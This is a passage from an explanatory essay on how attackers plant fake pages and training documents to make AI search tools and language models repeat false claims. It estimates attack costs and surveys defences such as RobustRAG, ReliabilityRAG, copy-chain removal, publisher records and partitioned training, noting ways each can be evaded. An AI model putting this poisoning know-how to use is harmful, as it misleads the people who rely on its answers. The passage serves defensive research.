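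Letting a model reason before answering made this worse in the two models that Luo and Chen tested with and without it. Reasoning raised the invented brand's appearance rate by 18 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 9 points for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The extra reasoning apparently justified what the pages said instead of leading the models back to brands from their training data.

Search can undo a training attack for the same reason. If a model has learned that the footbridge dates from 1913, then reads three accurate pages that give 1931, it will probably answer 1931. A false claim planted in training data is therefore most useful to an attacker when the system doesn't search, or when the search finds nothing on the subject.

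Planted pages succeeded less often for phones than for restaurants, which suggests that knowledge from training also protects a model against them. An attacker might therefore have reason to poison both the training data and the search results. In the Brooklyn Bridge example, the model's knowledge raises the price of the search attack from $26,000 to $3.5 million. An attacker who could first make the model unsure of the year would avoid most of that increase. Tian and Rizoiu found that false training statements can reduce a model's confidence in a true answer almost to zero before the answer changes, so making the model unsure might take less planted text than changing its answer.

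If 10,000 documents were enough to remove the protection, the combined attack would cost about $51,000. If it took a million, the attack would cost about $2.6 million, and the attacker would save much less. No published experiment has tested such a combination, and the attacker would have to wait for the next model before starting on the search results.

A page planted for search can also end up in training data with no further effort. Stoner argues that models trained on a snapshot taken before Wikipedia deleted the false championship could retain it. That is possible, but the claim was a single paragraph, and experiments that changed a model's beliefs used far more documents. The risk is greater for campaigns that publish thousands of pages, because deleting the pages does not remove them from snapshots and crawls that developers have already downloaded.

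Corrections also reach chatbots through both search results and training data. According to the blogger aritang, chatbots now identify the Apollo-9 as the fake product from CCTV's show, because news about the exposure has displaced the planted articles. Coverage of Germain's hot-dog hoax seems to have had the opposite effect, perhaps because far fewer outlets wrote about it. The Apollo-9 correction did not make chatbots more careful in general. The day after the broadcast, a video creator repeated the attack with a different invented product, and it worked.

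## Which defences raise the price of a fake consensus?

An attack costs (n ÷ s) × c, where n is the number of fakes that must get through, s is the share that gets through and c is the price of each fake. A defence can raise n, lower s or raise c. Most defences for AI search raise n, which achieves little if another fake costs about a dollar. Defences also make the system worse for honest users, usually by making it slower or less accurate, or by stopping it from giving some true answers.

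### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads ten pages together, one planted page can change what it makes of the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, a method that keeps the pages apart:

1. The model answers the question from each page alone, or answers "I don't know" if the page doesn't help.
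2. The system discards the "I don't know" answers.
3. The system combines the remaining answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For other questions, one version collects the keywords from each answer, drops the rare ones and has the model answer from the rest without seeing the pages. Another version builds the answer word by word, adding up the probabilities that the separate readings give to each next word.

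Each fake page can now corrupt only one of the answers the system combines. If one answer's lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of fakes, the fakes cannot change the result of a majority vote. Suppose ten honest pages about a well-documented bridge all give the right year. If four fakes replace four of them in the top ten, the right year still wins six votes to four. A fifth fake produces a tie. For the footbridge, which has three honest pages, three fakes are enough for a tie.

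The earlier price estimates for the two bridges already assumed a majority vote. Without one, a single fake might be enough. Poisoning the search results would then cost $24 instead of $96 for the footbridge, and at most $4,400 instead of $26,000 for the Brooklyn Bridge.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 quiz questions about the news, with ten Google results per question. Without an attack, the small model Mistral-7B answered 69% correctly without the defence and 71% with the keyword version. When one of the ten pages was planted, they could prove for 38% of the questions that the defended model's answer would stay correct whatever that page contained. An attack using false claims succeeded on 80% of the questions without the defence and 15% with it. The share of answers they could prove safe fell to zero when five of the ten pages were fake.

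The defence made answering 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. It also made longer answers worse. Mistral's short biographies scored 78 out of 100 without the defence, 65 with the keyword version and 71 with the better word-by-word version. A model that reads pages separately also can't easily combine facts from several of them, and the paper leaves such questions to future work. The keyword version does little for obscure topics, because its default settings remove no keywords when five or fewer pages offer an answer.

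Lu and Zhang tried the same idea on their news forecaster. It made one forecast from each article and one without any, then took the median. A single planted article flipped 18% of forecasts, compared with 56% without the defence. Lu and Zhang treat the 18% as noise, since 12% to 13% flip by chance. Five planted articles still flipped 52%, compared with 74% without the defence, because they supplied most of the roughly seven forecasts behind the median. The defence also improved accuracy when there was no attack, since this small model tended to raise its forecast whenever it read more articles.

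Stricter filtering for relevance backfired, raising the share of planted articles in what the model read from about 41% to 74%. Planted articles averaged 5.8 for relevance on a six-point scale and genuine ones 3.4, so a higher threshold removed mostly genuine news.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a search for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and ties go to the group with the higher-ranked pages. If the checks are perfect, the method removes every fake as long as fakes make up less than half of the pages. If the checks sometimes fail, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only when fakes make up no more than a fifth of the pages. The method lowers the quality of long answers much less than RobustRAG does. GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored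 81 without a defence, 80 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG.

A version for 50 pages repeatedly samples a few pages, favouring those ranked higher. It still did fairly well when the lowest-ranked 40% of pages were corrupt, but with the paper's default weights, those 20 pages receive less than 4% of the draws and the top seven receive more than half. The method therefore relies on high-ranked pages being hard to corrupt, but in Luo and Chen's shopping searches, the top result was the one most often open to public posting.

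Newer work still relies on an honest majority. *RAGSentinel* (2026) detects planted pages by how unusual they look in a model's internal representations, but its guarantee also assumes that most pages are honest. Xiang and colleagues argue that once malicious pages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the pages alone. A system then needs information from outside those pages.

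### Counting copies once

A majority is easy to fake if copies count towards it. Metales and colleagues compared each report with earlier ones and linked it to any that it seemed to copy, either because the text was nearly identical or because it added few new names, numbers or quotations. The model then received only the earliest report from each chain.

They tested this by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. The table shows the percentage of claims that two small models accepted:

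| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in plain copies | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Lies in reworded copies | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True claims | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

The result for plain copies is partly circular, because the same text-matching program had found those chains. The rewrite results don't have this problem. Text matching alone linked none of the 10,260 reworded copies, so nearly all of the improvement for rewrites came from checking for new names and numbers.

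When Llama 3.2 saw only one report per chain, its acceptance of true claims fell by ten percentage points, because repetition had been persuading it of true claims as well as false ones. The defence helps little when a model already believes a single report. In a simulated news stream, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 75% of copied lies when it saw every report and 65% when it saw one per chain.

A copy that the program misses looks like a second source. If the program catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are independent, an attacker who publishes ten copies gets at least one through 57% of the time. Publishing more copies therefore helps the attacker. The real risk may be lower because misses cluster on particular articles. When phi4 rewrote 20 articles ten times each, at least one copy escaped the check for new details in 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected from independent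 misses.

The defence removes the advantage of copying, but it does almost nothing against colluding sources, which don't copy each other. An attacker can still have a language model write separate pages at almost no cost.

### Requiring a record or a verified publisher

A source's history is harder to fake than its text. Maguluri and colleagues built a database that ranks sources by records from before the attack. A claim from a top-ranked source overrides any number of claims from lower-ranked ones. For the sentiment task, the record was each worker's score on a separate qualification test. The database was right on 92.7% of items whether the attacker added one fake per item or ten. When the researchers disabled the ranking and used the sources' stated confidence instead, accuracy fell to zero.

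When attacks are small, the ranking is somewhat less accurate than ACCU, one of the truth-discovery algorithms. ACCU scored 100% on the same task with five fakes per item, but larger attacks reduced its score to zero.

In theory, no number of new fakes can flip an answer if at least one top-ranked source gives the truth. This guarantee assumes that no fake can reach the top rank, but people sell old accounts and expired domains. An attacker would then mainly have to pay for one source with a good record instead of many without one. Honest newcomers also lose influence, however accurate they are. In the bookstore data, at most 25 of 895 shops could reach the top rank. The guarantee doesn't apply to questions that no top-ranked source has answered, and the footbridge question may well be one of them.

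TrustRank had a similar weakness on obscure topics, and lists of approved publishers probably share it. Lu and Zhang limited their forecaster to the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers in its database. This cut the share of forecasts flipped by five planted articles from obscure publishers from 74% to 14%, which was no more than noise. When there was no attack, forecasts were as accurate as before. But the questions came from forecasting sites and were about events likely to make the news, so they seldom depended on the roughly 8,600 excluded publishers, whereas a question about local history might.

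The list also relied on an unverified publisher label. When the planted articles carried the names of approved publishers, they flipped 77% of forecasts. Lu and Zhang conclude that such a defence needs proof of origin that an attacker can't forge, such as digitally signed news feeds or verified domains. A search engine that fetches a page itself already has a record of the page's domain, so an attacker would have to get the article onto an approved publisher's own site to pass as that publisher.

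However, a verified domain doesn't identify who wrote a forum post or a Wikipedia edit. Stoner's false card-game championship would have passed a check against a list of verified domains that included Wikipedia. For sites where anyone can post, a system would need to check the account's history as well as the domain.

Detecting machine-written text is a weaker defence than a record. Lu and Zhang removed articles whose wording was unusually predictable. At first, this filter caught every planted article and discarded 5% of genuine ones. When the planted articles were less predictable, 69% got through, and those flipped 67% of forecasts.

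### Sceptical prompts and consensus filters

Telling a model to be careful costs almost nothing, but in Luo and Chen's FORGE benchmark it often made the answers worse. They tested four defences against invented brands on three of the ten pages that each model read:

| Defence | Effect on the invented brands | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt urging caution about unfamiliar brands | Appeared in 10.5 percentage points more answers | Not reported |
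| Keep a brand only if the model also names it without reading any pages | 95% removed | 62–79% |
| Keep a brand only if it appears on at least four of the ten pages | 90% removed | 52–73% |
| Put editorial pages first, then shops, then user posts | 17% removed | None |

The warning prompt raised the rate by an average of 24 points for the six closed models and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the six open models, it lowered the rate by about 3 points. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning makes a model think about a name it might otherwise have passed over. They also found that when open models considered an invented brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they were fooled. A warning may lead a model to start considering a brand without reasoning long enough to reject it.

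Another possible cause is that the prompt also told models to give weight to agreement between sources, which the invented brand seemed to have because it was on the top three pages. Chen and colleagues got better results by telling models to require two or three independent sources, which lowered the success rate of three agreeing fakes on both models they tested. But their planted pages were entirely fake, whereas FORGE changed only a name on real pages. Together, the two experiments give little reason to rely on a prompt.

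The second filter's 90% success depends on the size of the attack. The researchers had altered three pages and the filter required four, so a fourth altered page would probably have defeated it. Honest brands with little coverage can't pass the filter so easily. Reordering the pages was less effective against the fakes but removed no genuine recommendations. It lowered the invented brands' rate from 50.4% to 42.1% across six open models, with a drop in every model.

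### Defences for training data

Developers routinely remove duplicates from training data, but this does little against planted comments. When Graf and colleagues added a step that removes duplicate documents to their simulated pipeline, just as many comments survived. This is probably because each comment was on a different web page, so the pages weren't duplicates even if the comments were similar. Comparing individual comments instead of whole pages could work better, but an attacker could reword the comments.

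Graf and colleagues list several measures that target comments directly, none of which they tested:

- Strip comments from pages before training, or filter them separately from the main text.
- Give less weight to pages where people can post without an account.
- Compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.
- Encourage websites to require accounts, limit how fast people can post and moderate repetitive comments.

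These measures would lower s. If stripping removed nine comments in ten, the price of planting a false date for the footbridge would rise from $5,100 to about $51,000. But models would also lose useful comments, such as corrections from people who know a subject well. A change to WordPress's default settings could also make a large difference, because 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress.

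Partitioned training can give a mathematical guarantee that limits the influence of each planted document. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi used a fixed calculation on each training example to assign it to one of k parts. They trained a separate model on each part and let the models vote. A planted document enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 models give the true answer and 200 give the false one, a lead of 600 votes. Each planted document, whatever it contains, can move at most one vote from true to false, which cuts the lead by two. An attacker therefore needs at least 300 documents to produce a tie. In Levine and Feizi's image-recognition tests, the method guaranteed the correct label for at least half of the test images even if an attacker added or removed more than 500 training images.

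*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested the method on ImageNet64×64, a larger image collection than earlier studies of guaranteed defences had used, though this is still far from training a large language model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that these voting methods are poorly suited to generating text, where a model chooses a series of tokens instead of a single label. It introduces a version that calculates the minimum number of planted examples needed to make a model produce a particular harmful word or phrase.

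A serious obstacle is how little data each model would get. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 1,000 models would leave each with 5.9 billion, about what Graf and colleagues used for models with 150 million parameters. Even if all 1,000 models agreed, their answer would be guaranteed only against fewer than 500 planted documents. Protecting against the 10,000 documents used in some false-fact experiments would take more than 20,000 models, each with less than 300 million tokens.

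Partitioning also fails for little-known facts. If only three documents give the footbridge's opening year, at most three of the 1,000 models will receive it.

### True claims that only one source reports

The footbridge shows a general problem with requiring corroboration as a defence. Every true claim has few sources when it is new, and many never gain more, so a rule that requires wide agreement rejects these claims along with false ones. The rule can also be harder for honest people to satisfy than for attackers. If a system requires two sources, an attacker can buy a second page for about a dollar, while a local historian who has found the correct date in an archive has to wait for somebody else to confirm it.

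Metales and colleagues used their simulated news stream to test a rule that accepted any claim with two separate chains of reports. The rule accepted 80% of true claims when one in five had a single source, but only 22% when four in five did. It also accepted 43% to 46% of copied lies and, in a related test, all of the lies from colluding sources.

Removing copies did much less harm when a language model made the decision. After copies were removed, phi4 accepted one to three percentage points fewer of the true claims, whether few or many of those claims had a single source. The model had more room for judgement than the counting rule, but it accepted only about half of the true claims even before copies were removed.

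One reply to the objection is that a system can abstain instead of accepting or rejecting a claim. When Metales and colleagues let models answer "unsure", phi4 did so for about two-thirds of the invented claims that had one report. With three copies of the report, it called 96% of them true, so abstaining works best if the system removes copies first. Abstaining also softens the effect of a warning that all the reports share one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rejected true and false claims alike after such a warning, but it answered "unsure" every time when given that option.

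Abstaining lets an attacker suppress a true answer, which can be easier than replacing it. Suppose a system answers only if one date leads by at least two votes, and three honest pages say the footbridge opened in 1931. An attacker now needs five fakes to get 1913 as the answer, one more than under a plain majority vote, but only two to make the system abstain.

Showing where the disagreement lies avoids some of that damage. An answer could say that the town council gives 1931, and that ten pages give 1913 but all appear to come from one blog. Readers would still see the claim with little support and could judge the two origins. The system should present its count of separate origins as a maximum, because software can find evidence that two pages share a source but can't prove that they don't, and colluding pages would still look separate. None of these studies tested whether people make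 better decisions when they see such a count.

A system could also require more support only where a mistake would do serious harm. In the footbridge example, each independent source multiplied the Bayesian reader's odds for a claim by four. Starting from even odds, that reader needs only one source if wrongly accepting the claim is no worse than wrongly rejecting it, as might be true of a restaurant recommendation. If wrongly accepting it is 100 times worse, as it might be for the dose of a medicine, the reader needs four.

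But four fake pages cost only about $4 at the price Liu and colleagues paid, so requiring more sources would barely protect the medical answer on its own. The system would also have to require sources that are expensive to fake, such as a verified publisher with a long record. A new restaurant could still appear based on one honest review, but a doctor who noticed a new side effect would first have to persuade an established journal or a regulator, and patients would wait longer for the warning.
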